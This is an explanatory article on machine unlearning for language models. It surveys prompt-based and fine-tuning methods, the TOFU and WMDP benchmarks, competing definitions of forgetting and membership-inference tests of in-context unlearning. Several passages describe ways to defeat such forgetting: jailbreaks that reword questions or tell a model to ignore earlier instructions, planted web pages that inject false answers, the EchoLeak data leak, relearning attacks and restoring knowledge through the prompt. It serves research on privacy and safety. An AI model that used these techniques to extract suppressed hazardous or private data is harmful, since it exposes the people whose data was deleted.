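# Making language models forget with corrupted prompts and training text, and whether the forgetting holds under attack

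## How altered input can make a model act as if it does not know

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget something, such as a patient's record or the text of a novel. Most methods for language models, the systems behind chatbots, change the model itself, but others change only its input. False examples, numerical noise, an instruction to feign ignorance or a misleading document can each make the model answer more like one that never learned the fact. A related approach trains the model further on false text. Both approaches take far less computation than retraining the model from scratch. Whether someone can still recover the fact is a separate and harder question.

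### What a model stores and what it takes in

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of six words, quick, quicker, quickest, fast, faster and fastest, that need only four tokens, "quick", "fast", "er" and "est". The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures some of the token's meaning. For example, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result close to the embedding of "queen". The embeddings then pass through many layers of calculation with the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set by training. The output is a probability for every token that might come next.

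A language model is trained to predict how text continues. Given "My cat likes playing with the", a training program adjusts the model's weights to make "ball" a more probable continuation. Repeating this across an enormous body of text stores facts in the weights as a by-product. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen material, such as pairs of questions and answers.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. It usually holds more than the user's question, because companies that run chatbots add their own instructions. A model can also learn from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. If the prompt contains a few film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", the model will label the next review in the same way. Researchers call this in-context learning. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, were the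 first to use it to make a model forget. They reasoned that if a model can learn from correct examples in the prompt, false ones might undo what it learned in training.

### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Privacy law is the oldest motive for making models forget. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to erase a person's data on request "without undue delay". Researchers often take this to cover trained models as well as databases, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed.

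Copyright raises a different problem because it protects the expression of a work, not the facts in it. A model may discuss a novel that it must not recite, whereas paraphrasing someone's medical history violates their privacy as much as repeating the original. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, cite complaints of both kinds: newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though the fine was overturned after a court challenge.

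Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but a carefully worded prompt can get past a refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the hazardous knowledge would be safer, because it could not provide that knowledge even if the refusal failed.

The most direct way to make a model forget documents is to delete them from the training data and train again from scratch. Researchers treat the result as the standard for success: a retrained reference model that never saw the forget set (the material to forget) and saw all of the retain set (the rest). But retraining is very expensive. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) cites millions of dollars' worth of data and computing, and deletion requests arrive over time. A company could save them up and retrain in batches, as Bogen and colleagues observe, but every batch would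 throw away the earlier training. An engineer also can't delete a single record from the model, because the weights don't have a separate row for each fact as a database would.

### One birthplace, four ways in

Suppose a model has learned that Ragna Tveiten, an invented novelist, was born in Bergen. The operator, the company that runs the model, wants it to respond to "Where was Ragna Tveiten born?" as if it had never seen her name.

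The simplest input to alter is the text of the prompt. The operator can put a false example before the user's question, the same question with "Lisbon" as its answer, or can give the model an instruction. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, used an instruction for the Harry Potter books, with a prefix telling the model to answer "as if you never knew about it".

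The operator can also leave the words of the prompt unchanged and corrupt their embeddings. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first run a classifier, a small separate model that predicts whether a question concerns the forget set. If it does, software alters the embeddings before the main calculation begins. In their standard version, it changes only the first number in each token's list. When a user types Tveiten's name, the model calculates with slightly different numbers, and "Bergen" is no longer the most likely answer. A question about Henrik Ibsen should reach the model unaltered.

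According to Liu and colleagues, returning a stock refusal once the classifier has fired would reveal that the operator is hiding something. A model that had never learned about Tveiten would be very unlikely to refuse and would probably guess instead.

Altered input can also come from retrieved documents. Many systems search the web or a private collection and paste what they find into the prompt, so a planted page that gives Tveiten's birthplace as Lisbon can lead the model to answer Lisbon instead of Bergen. Operators can also plant text themselves. Xu and colleagues describe a method that retrieves text written for a particular forgetting request and uses it to steer the response.

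The last input someone can alter is the training data, for example by fine-tuning the model on false biographies in which Tveiten comes from Lisbon. Unlike altering the prompt, the embeddings or the retrieved page, this changes the model's weights.

If the weights are unchanged, they still hold Bergen, and the model will give that answer when asked the same question without the alteration. This is suppression: the knowledge no longer appears in the answers, whether or not it remains in the weights. Removal means that the knowledge is gone from the weights and nobody can recover it from them. Training on false text might achieve either. The new weights may have lost Bergen or may merely favour Lisbon, and testing is the only way to find out which. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression, including many that modify the weights.

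Removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will never output it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a telephone number that a model might produce from the general pattern of telephone numbers, even after retraining without that one. Likewise, a model trained on no text about Tveiten might answer "Bergen", because her name is Norwegian and Bergen is a large Norwegian city. A fair test therefore measures whether the model is more likely to answer "Bergen" than a model that was never trained on text about her.

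Much of this counts as prompt injection, the insertion of text into a model's input by someone other than the user who is asking. An operator's hidden prefix and an attacker's planted web page differ in purpose and authority, but they work in nearly the same way because both reach the model as tokens in the same sequence. Attackers can do more than make a model give a false birthplace. Xu and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which a crafted input caused a deployed assistant to leak data from connected applications. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues warn that users can sometimes override a provider's secret instructions with contrary ones.

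### TOFU: forgetting authors who never existed

It is hard to determine how many training documents mention a real person, and impractical to train a reference model without those documents. Maini and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing people. Their benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), has 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each, all written by GPT-4. The researchers fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, because in a trial batch of 50 authors GPT-4 had given most of them birth years in the 1970s and often used the words "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles.

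Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned small open models on all 4,000 pairs, which raised Llama-2-7B's score for overlap with the true answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is to make such a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the set. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 40, 200 and 400 questions for these three sizes, plus 100 questions about real authors and 117 about the wider world to detect collateral damage. Because the model learned the facts through fine-tuning, producing a reference model takes only one more fine-tuning run. This makes the test less realistic, as they acknowledge, since most of what people want forgotten entered during the original training. Even so, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto test bed for language models, and new work was still using it in October 2026.

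TOFU's main score is forget quality, and it takes two steps to compute. The first is a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of the right answer, reworded

Each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer. The rewording matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model trained on. For example, a model that remembers Tveiten might give 0.60 to "Tveiten's birthplace is Bergen" and an average of 0.06 to the same sentence with other cities, which makes its truth ratio 0.1. A reference model that was not trained on text about her might give 0.20 and 0.18, a ratio of 0.9.

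A single question proves little, so the second step compares the two models over the whole forget set with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible cut-off, the test computes the share of each model's ratios that fall below it, then takes the largest difference between the shares. The forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For example, with a forget set of 40 questions, the difference might be largest at a cut-off of 0.5. If 30 ratios from the model that is meant to have forgotten fall below that cut-off, and only 10 from the reference model do, the difference is 0.5 and the forget quality is about 0.0001, a poor result. If the counts are 18 and 10, the difference is 0.2 and the forget quality is about 0.4, a good result.

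*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) follows the convention that a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. For scale, Maini and colleagues got 0.90 when they compared two different models trained on the same data, using questions from that data. They got 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ when they used the forget set to compare a reference model with one that had kept everything.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses the p-value to choose between settings of a method but warns that p-values are not directly comparable as measures of how strongly a model has forgotten. One reason is that they depend on sample size. The gap of 0.2 that passed comfortably with 40 questions would give a p-value of about 0.0000002 with 400.

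Maini and colleagues raise a different problem: a model so damaged that it outputs gibberish may still score well on forget quality, because it may assign equally low probability to right and wrong answers. They therefore report forget quality alongside model utility, which combines nine scores on the material the model should keep, in a way that lets one very bad score greatly lower the result. Both measures were needed, because on the larger forget sets the models that scored well on forget quality had become unusable. On the smallest set, none of the four methods they tried reached a forget quality of 0.05.

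### WMDP: hazardous knowledge by multiple choice

The other main benchmark, WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), tests real knowledge with four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent. Li and colleagues describe a set of 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the size of the public release as 3,668. Publishing actual weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions cover its precursors, closely related topics and components. To check that this indirect approach works, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

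Li and colleagues also introduced CUT, an unlearning method that changes the model's weights and is now better known as RMU. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and its cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0, but its scores in the related subjects of ordinary virology and computer security fell sharply.

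WMDP has no counterpart to TOFU's reference model, so a score at chance, 25 per cent, has to serve as the sign of ignorance, which is a weaker standard. Li and colleagues consider that a low score probably means the model lacks the knowledge for misuse, and that a high score does not make it dangerous, since building a weapon takes more than isolated facts. But a model could score near 25 per cent while the answers remain in its weights. A score far below 25 per cent would even suggest that they do, because a model needs some trace of the right answer to avoid it so consistently.

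### What the person asking can get at

How well a fact is hidden depends on who is asking. Thaker and colleagues assume an "honest but curious" user, who asks plain questions about Tveiten and does not try to trick the system. With that user, the operator may only need to change the model's answers.

A hostile user can attempt a jailbreak by rewording the question, inventing a role for the model to play, or telling it to ignore whatever came before. Liu and colleagues take into account jailbreaks against both their classifier and the model behind it.

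Some services also return the probabilities of the output tokens, which can reveal knowledge missing from the answer. For example, the model may answer "Lisbon" but assign "Bergen" nearly the same probability and every other city a much lower one. TOFU's truth ratio uses this kind of evidence, so it can detect when a model has only stopped giving the right answer.

Someone who holds the model's weights can mount the strongest attacks. If the forgetting depends on a corrupted prompt, they can run the model without the corruption. If an unlearning method has changed the weights, they can examine the model's internal activity for traces of the fact, or try relearning, a little further training that may bring the fact back. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public. Thaker and colleagues add that if the weights were released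 before the deletion request, the old copies still hold the data whatever the operator does next. Liu and colleagues assume that users never see the weights, and try to match the reference model only in its outputs.

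## Arguments from definitions: does suppression count as forgetting?

The standard definition of forgetting compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten, but researchers disagree about whether to compare the models' weights or their answers. Adding a hidden prompt doesn't change the weights, so it always fails the first comparison, but it might pass the second.

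### Two readings of one standard

Training involves chance. The program reads its examples in a random order, for instance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights, and nobody can demand that an unlearned model have exactly the weights of a retrained one. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) therefore defines deletion through probabilities: the deletion procedure must produce each possible model as often as retraining without the record would. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use a looser version with two tolerances, ε and δ:

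Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ, and the same with X and Y exchanged

Here X is the result of unlearning, Y is the result of retraining, and S is any set of possible results. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20 per cent of retraining runs would produce a model that gives Ragna Tveiten's birthplace as Bergen. Then roughly 17 to 23 per cent of unlearning runs must produce such a model.

The "results" can be weights or outputs. In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) define both versions for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The weight version requires unlearning to produce the same distribution of weights as retraining, while the output version, which they named weak unlearning, requires only the same distribution of outputs. They proposed weak unlearning because researchers understand too little about how neural networks store knowledge to expect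 the stronger version. Any procedure that satisfies the weight version also satisfies the output version, because the weights determine the outputs.

Adding a hidden instruction or corrupting a prompt's embeddings leaves the weights unchanged, so neither technique can satisfy the weight reading. Liu and colleagues adopt a looser version of the output reading for their corrupted prompts. They average a set of scores for the model with corrupted prompts, divide by the reference model's average, and aim for a ratio near 1. But models with the same average can still behave differently. Two models might each answer 20 per cent of birthplace questions correctly, but not the same ones.

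A lot also depends on which prompts the comparison covers. Baumhauer and colleagues draw the inputs from the same source as ordinary data, where jailbreaks would be rare. Liu and colleagues start from the stricter aim of similar outputs for every input. Under that aim, the corrupted-prompt model fails if even one jailbreak extracts "Bergen" from it but not from the reference model, and testers can find this failure without looking at the weights.

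Suppressing an answer too thoroughly is also a failure. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, prove a lower bound on the error. Suppose the reference model would answer "Bergen" with probability 0.20, because Tveiten's name is Norwegian, and the operator suppresses that answer to 0.01. The two models' answer distributions then differ by at least 0.19, however well they agree on everything else. If a page in the retain set also mentions her birthplace, the reference model may answer "Bergen" confidently, and a model that has forgotten correctly should do the same.

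### The case for judging by outputs

Thaker and colleagues argue that unlearning matters only when a company keeps its weights private and users query the model through an interface, because unlearning cannot withdraw weights that are already public. They note that these users see only the model's outputs, and that a prompt or a filter could in principle produce the same outputs as fine-tuning.

Thaker and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody had conclusively shown unlearning by fine-tuning to be harder to undo than unlearning by prompt. They were responding to the usual argument that fine-tuning, unlike a prompt, removes the data from the model. They cited work that had extracted Harry Potter material from a model fine-tuned to forget it, but granted that prompts may be more open to jailbreaks, since the data remains in the weights.

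They also admit that their own filter for TOFU, which withholds answers about the forgotten authors, would fail the benchmark's statistical comparison with the retrained reference model. They argue that someone using the interface never has both models to compare. But this changes the goal from matching a retrained model to keeping information from users.

*FAST* (2023) defends filters more formally, with a theorem under which filtering a generative model's outputs can count as weak unlearning. The theorem assumes that the filtered model and a retrained model both come close to the distribution of the retained data, so they must also be close to each other. It does not show that any particular filter gets that close, which is the difficult part.

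### What the operator still holds

Baumhauer and colleagues found a loophole in their definition of weak unlearning. A company could train a new model without the deleted data, keep the old one, and send every question to the new one. The outputs would fully meet the definition, but the company would have deleted nothing. They concluded that weak unlearning is a suitable standard only for people acting in good faith. Hiding a fact with a prompt also keeps the old model and takes less computing, but the old model still answers the questions.

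Neel and colleagues call this kind of leftover a "secret state". Some of their algorithms keep one on purpose, because it makes deletion more efficient, and publish only a version of the model with random noise added. They can prove that the published version meets the standard, but only for convex models, which are much simpler than language models. They also note that keeping a secret state requires more trust in the system's security. A hidden prompt requires this trust too, because anyone who steals the weights, or an engineer who drops the prefix during an update, gets "Bergen" back at once.

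Suppression can even require the operator to keep the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter must contain some record of what it should block. Cong and colleagues' method has a similar drawback. It leaves the main model unchanged and uses two small helper models, one of them trained on the forget set, to correct the main model's output scores as it answers. A company that used this method for Tveiten's deletion request would then have another model trained on her data.

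*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues from information theory that a model's output can carry no more information than the internal activity that produced it, and may carry much less. A method can therefore make the last stage, which turns that activity into words, insensitive to a fact that the earlier layers still encode.

Models can learn skills as well as facts. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a company that trained a model on another firm's worked mathematical solutions without permission. A filter could block every question in that dataset, but the model would still solve new problems better than if it had never seen the solutions. This counts against treating suppression as forgetting, even under the output reading, if the comparison with the reference model includes new problems.

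### Why a match in weights proves little by itself

The weight reading also has a loophole, because different datasets can lead to practically the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed this. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which averages the adjustments computed from a handful of examples. A dishonest company could go through its training log, find each step that used Tveiten's record, and substitute other examples that average to nearly the same adjustment. The forged log would then show the existing model being trained on data that never included her.

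Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a Lego castle from friends' bricks. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder paints it to look like another friend's and pretends never to have used it. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so an auditor has to check what the company did and cannot rely on the final weights. Hidden prompts still don't count as unlearning by this standard, since an honest record of the procedure would show that no retraining took place.

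Retraining from scratch without a deleted value can still reveal that value. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves this with a service that publishes the median of its records. Suppose the records are 30, 41 and 58, so the service publishes 41. Someone who sees this changes the other two records to 41. When the original 41 is then replaced by 25, the median is still 41, even if the service recomputes it from scratch. Something similar could happen to a language model if web pages repeated its answers about Tveiten and the company then retrained on those pages.

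### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect removal would not control what a model does. In its example, a model defines a cat as something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. A developer who wants the model never to discuss tigers can remove that concept completely, but not "big" and "striped", because the model needs them to identify zebras. A user can then describe a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about it as before.

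Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent is a user who describes a bomb's properties to a model that still knows chemistry. Better unlearning would not help, because even a model that never saw the forbidden material can learn it from the prompt in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues infer that developers will need to filter prompts and answers whatever they do to the weights, but expect filters to have limits too.

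The argument is conceptual, and its strength depends on how well a given model learns from its prompt. Developers may be able to weaken that ability for chosen subjects. One model released with *Deep Ignorance* (2025) was trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. A further safeguard, added after training, made the model more resistant to attempts to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

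Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy out of their argument, which is much weaker in that case. A tiger is a combination of features that the model has already learned, but nobody can work out Tveiten's birthplace from general knowledge. A user who put "Bergen" back through the prompt would have to know it already, so the answer would tell them nothing new. Guessing cities doesn't help if the model never read about her, because it has no information linking her to Bergen rather than to any other large Norwegian city. A model that is only suppressing the fact, however, may respond differently to the right name.

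There are exceptions. If a search tool pastes a page about Tveiten into the prompt, a model with no information about her in its weights can still state her birthplace, even though the person asking didn't supply it. A user may also know private facts from which others follow. Given a list of her prescriptions that includes insulin, almost any model could conclude that she probably has diabetes.

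Bogen and colleagues describe a statistical version of this. A user enters someone's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's health from what it learned about similar people. They add that even a wrong inference may violate that person's privacy. Removal therefore protects an arbitrary fact, such as a telephone number, much better than it protects a diagnosis that other details make likely.

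The same limit applies to copyright. Bogen and colleagues show a picture resembling Mickey Mouse that came from CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed images. Those images included people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, which were enough for the model to produce a resemblance.

### Words, law and experiment

Part of the disagreement is about the term "machine unlearning", and it could remain even if the researchers agreed on everything a system does. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for attempts to match a retrained model, and they class prompts as external filters. But they accept that preventing disclosure is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs. Thaker and colleagues accept that their guardrails do not meet the formal definitions.

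Other questions are for courts and legislators. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the right to be forgotten. The ruling required Google to keep certain links out of search results in the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. That is close to the output reading. Hiding the answers may do nothing for someone who complains that a company trained on their data without consent. Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably not comply with a statute that called for removing training data.

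Whether matching outputs mean that the knowledge is gone is a factual question, and Lee, Foote and colleagues tested it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a small language model on English and Korean and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. If forgetting is judged by outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 more steps, the imitator learned Korean much faster than the reference model. They found the same result with multiplication and division.

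Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same outputs, and it relearned about as slowly as the reference model, so the difference came from the old weights. This supports Thaker and colleagues' doubts about fine-tuning, but it also shows that some methods are harder to undo. One method that Lee and colleagues developed partly scrambles the weights of an unlearned model, then retrains it on that model's earlier outputs. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as full retraining did, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. But these experiments tested unlearning of whole skills in small models, and a single fact such as a birthplace might behave differently.

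## False labels in the prompt, tested by membership inference

In-context unlearning (ICUL) is meant to make a model answer as if it had been retrained without the data to be forgotten, while keeping its weights unchanged. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed it for operators who can query a model but cannot change it, for instance because another company runs it. They suggest using it as a patch until a retrained version is ready. They devised a statistical test, LiRA-Forget, to measure how easily a tester can tell the patched model from one that never saw the data.

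### Building the prompt

ICUL starts from a model that someone has fine-tuned on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The operator writes a block of text to go in front of every question. It opens with the reviews to be forgotten, each with a wrong label. Two, four or six other training reviews follow, picked at random and labelled correctly, and the user's question comes last. With one review to forget and four correct examples, the full prompt might be:

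```
Review: The plot never wakes up. Sentiment: Positive
Review: A warm and clever comedy. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Two hours I would like back. Sentiment: Negative
Review: The whole cast is superb. Sentiment: Positive
Review: Loud, long and empty. Sentiment: Negative
Review: The plot never wakes up. Sentiment:
```

The first review is negative in the training data, so the label on the first line is false. The model supplies the word after the final "Sentiment:". A user could put any review on that line, but the test uses the forgotten one to check for traces of training. For question answering, ICUL replaces the right answer with a random one from the dataset. Ragna Tveiten's birthplace might become "Lisbon", or something that isn't a place.

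The correct examples keep the false label from changing the model's prediction too much. A model that was never trained on "The plot never wakes up" would probably still call it negative, because it sounds negative, but with less confidence than a model trained on the right answer. ICUL has to remove only that extra confidence, and a false label alone may push the model most of the way to "Positive".

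### Deriving LiRA-Forget

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The simplest method relies on confidence, since models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. But almost any model will be confident that "A wonderful film" is positive, whether or not it trained on that review. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore compared a model's confidence on each example with the confidence of other models that had or hadn't trained on it. In their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), these other models are shadow models, stand-ins that the tester trains on random samples of similar data, some with the example and some without. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard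 LiRA as the best attack of its kind when false alarms must be very rare.

LiRA tests whether a model trained on an example. Pawelczyk and colleagues adapted it to test whether the model trained on the example and then underwent unlearning, or never trained on it at all. Unlearning has succeeded if even the best possible test can't tell these two cases apart.

A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies that best test. For any tolerated rate of false alarms, the tester should compute how probable the evidence is in each case and divide one probability by the other. Ideally the evidence would be the entire model, but nobody can compute such probabilities for billions of weights. LiRA-Forget uses one number per forgotten example instead:

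score = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model gives to the true label. Carlini and colleagues use this formula because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the scores roughly follow a Gaussian, or bell curve. A tester can fit a Gaussian using only a mean and a standard deviation, and so needs fewer shadow models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained ten shadow models for each test, five with the forget set in their training data and five without. They gave the ICUL prompt to the five that had trained on it, recorded the scores, and fitted a Gaussian to them. They fitted a second Gaussian to the scores of the other five, which needed no unlearning. The test statistic is then:

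Λ = height of the "unlearned" curve at the observed score ÷ height of the "never trained" curve at the same score

When the forget set has several examples, the heights for all of them are multiplied together before the division.

Suppose that for the review "The plot never wakes up", the never-trained models have a mean score of 2.0 and the ICUL models have a mean of 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A tester receives a model of unknown history that gives "Negative" a probability of 0.95, a score of about 2.94. At that score, the ICUL curve has a height of 0.54 and the never-trained curve has a height of 0.13, so their ratio Λ is about 4. A model that trained on the review and then had it suppressed is therefore about four times as likely to produce this score as one that never trained on it.

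Whether a Λ of 4 is enough to flag a model depends on how many false alarms the tester will accept. The false positive rate is the share of never-trained models that the test wrongly flags, and the true positive rate is the share of unlearned models that it rightly flags. In this example, a false positive rate of 0.01 requires a cut-off at a score of 3.16, where Λ is about 6, so the test would not flag the model above. About 9 per cent of ICUL models would score higher than the cut-off, for a true positive rate of 0.09. Without the ICUL prompt, the trained models might have a mean score of 4.0, and the test would flag 95 per cent of them. If ICUL worked perfectly, the two curves would coincide and the test would flag 1 per cent of ICUL models, the same as its false positive rate, so 0.01 counts as chance in the results below.

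Carlini and colleagues explain why such low rates matter by comparing two attacks. One identifies 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about any user. Only the first attack threatens anyone's privacy, although both have the same average accuracy.

### Results on Bloom and Llama-2

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested openly available Bloom models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. They fine-tuned them on 25,000 examples from each of four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), Amazon (product reviews), AG-News (articles sorted into four subjects) and SQuAD (questions and answers). The forget sets had 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples.

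The researchers compared ICUL with gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set and changes the weights so that the right labels become less probable. At a false positive rate of 0.01, ICUL left the forgotten examples harder to detect than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons, all on classification tasks. But gradient ascent was a weak baseline, and with 5 or 10 deletions it did worse than no unlearning. It was also the only earlier method for language models that the researchers could find, so the result is little evidence of how ICUL compares with the weight-changing methods that came later.

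Gradient ascent damaged accuracy on new examples less when the forget set was small. At 20 deletions its accuracy dropped sharply, while ICUL's stayed about the same. ICUL also worked somewhat better in larger models. With ten SST-2 reviews to forget, it cut the detection rate by 42 per cent in the smallest Bloom model and by 54 per cent in the largest.

On SQuAD, the researchers tested ICUL without gradient ascent. With five deletions, the true positive rate fell from 0.0241 to 0.0183 and accuracy from 72.0 to 68.7 per cent. With ten, the true positive rate fell from 0.0247 to 0.0140 and accuracy from 72.2 to 60.3 per cent. At those rates, in 1,000 cases where the model had trained on the examples, the test would have caught about 25 before ICUL and 14 after it, while random guessing would have caught 10. The gain in privacy is small, and the 12-point loss of accuracy affects every user,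 including those whose questions have nothing to do with the forgotten examples.

Accuracy on the classification tasks held up with 20 false labels in the prompt, which is a little surprising given the results in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025). Krishna Kumar gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts in which every label was false. One false example lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it on SST-2 from 90.4 to 47.4 per cent, about chance. The correct examples in ICUL's prompts may explain the difference, or its models may have been less affected by false labels because they had been fine-tuned on 25,000 true ones.

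### Which part of the prompt does the work

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using a Bloom model with 1.1 billion parameters and one SST-2 review to forget. The membership inference results were further from chance when they left the true label on that review than when they used the false label, so adding examples to the prompt is not enough on its own.

In the next test, the prompt included a random training review with a false label and left out the review to be forgotten. At false positive rates of 0.01 and below, this worked much less well than the ICUL prompt. This is the most informative of these experiments because it shows that the forgotten review itself has to be in the prompt, which rules out the possibility that a false label merely makes the model less sure of everything.

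Varying the number of correct examples confirmed that they are needed. The results are given as AUC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen unlearned case higher than a randomly chosen never-trained one; 0.5 is chance. Without unlearning, the AUC was 0.58. With the false label and only two correct examples, it rose to 0.67 because the model's confidence in the true label had dropped unusually low. Four or six correct examples usually gave the best results. An operator would have to run the test to find the right number, since a bad choice can make a review easier to identify as training data than it was before unlearning.

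These experiments do not show how far the forgetting extends. LiRA-Forget tests the model on the forgotten review in its original wording, a few lines below a copy with a false label, so the model may be drawing on that copy. Training on a review can also affect how a model judges similar reviews, and the test does not measure whether ICUL undoes that effect.

### How much the test could have missed

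The test used only ten shadow models, and a weak test makes any unlearning method look good. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64, because a Gaussian fitted to a handful of scores is unreliable. Each ICUL curve is fitted to five scores. The cut-off for a false positive rate of 0.01 lies far out in the tail of the curve, which is very hard to estimate from so few. Pawelczyk and colleagues used ten models to limit computing time, as their main comparison already took about 1,800 GPU hours.

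More shadow models do change the results for other methods. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same test on image classifiers with 128 shadow models for each curve, and also tested a language model, PaLM 2. They found that the weaker tests common in unlearning research had substantially overstated how well unlearning protects privacy. Some methods made some forgotten examples harder to detect but others easier. Two leading methods also increased the exposure of more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to delete. These methods all change the model's weights, so the findings don't transfer directly to ICUL. But ICUL's published results are averages, which could hide the same unevenness.

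A good result after unlearning is also hard to credit to the method if the tester couldn't tell trained examples from new ones beforehand, as Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge. This could seriously limit the test for knowledge from a model's original training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA at scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. When a model saw each text only once, which is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7. In one small model, training twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

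LiRA-Forget's tester sees a model only after unlearning, but a real attacker who uses the model regularly could also have asked the same question beforehand. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that comparing the two versions reveals more than ordinary membership inference on the original model. With ICUL, a sudden drop in the model's confidence about one review would suggest that the review was in the training data and that someone had asked for its deletion.

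The ICUL experiments also did not include hostile prompts, such as telling the model to disregard the examples above. The tasks were short, with one right label or answer, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say it is still unclear how to use or evaluate ICUL for open-ended writing.

### Keeping the data in order to forget it

Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate ICUL with an invented financial record for a woman named Alice, containing her net worth, her zip code and a score of "Positive". To make the model forget her, the operator puts the record in the prompt with the score changed to "Neutral" but her name, net worth and zip code unchanged. The experiment with the random review suggests that the operator can't leave these details out, because ICUL works much better when the prompt contains the actual example.

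So the operator has to keep Alice's record for as long as the model is in use, even though she asked for its deletion, and send it with every user's question. If another company runs the model, that company also receives the record each time. The correctly labelled examples also come from the training data, so the prompt may contain the records of people who made no deletion request.

Someone might steal the prompt, which would reveal Alice's details in plain text and the fact that she had wanted them deleted. The false label would offer little protection in a task with only two labels, because anyone who knew how ICUL works could reverse it. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite research that reconstructed prompts from a model's output probabilities, but they leave open whether this would work against ICUL.

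The prompt also grows with each deletion request. On Llama-2, one answer took 0.42 seconds with one deletion and 1.64 seconds with 20, while a model altered by gradient ascent took about 0.40 seconds regardless of the number of deletions. ICUL needed less memory, about 30 gigabytes for a single deletion compared with 65 for gradient ascent. But Pawelczyk and colleagues consider larger deletion requests infeasible with the present design.

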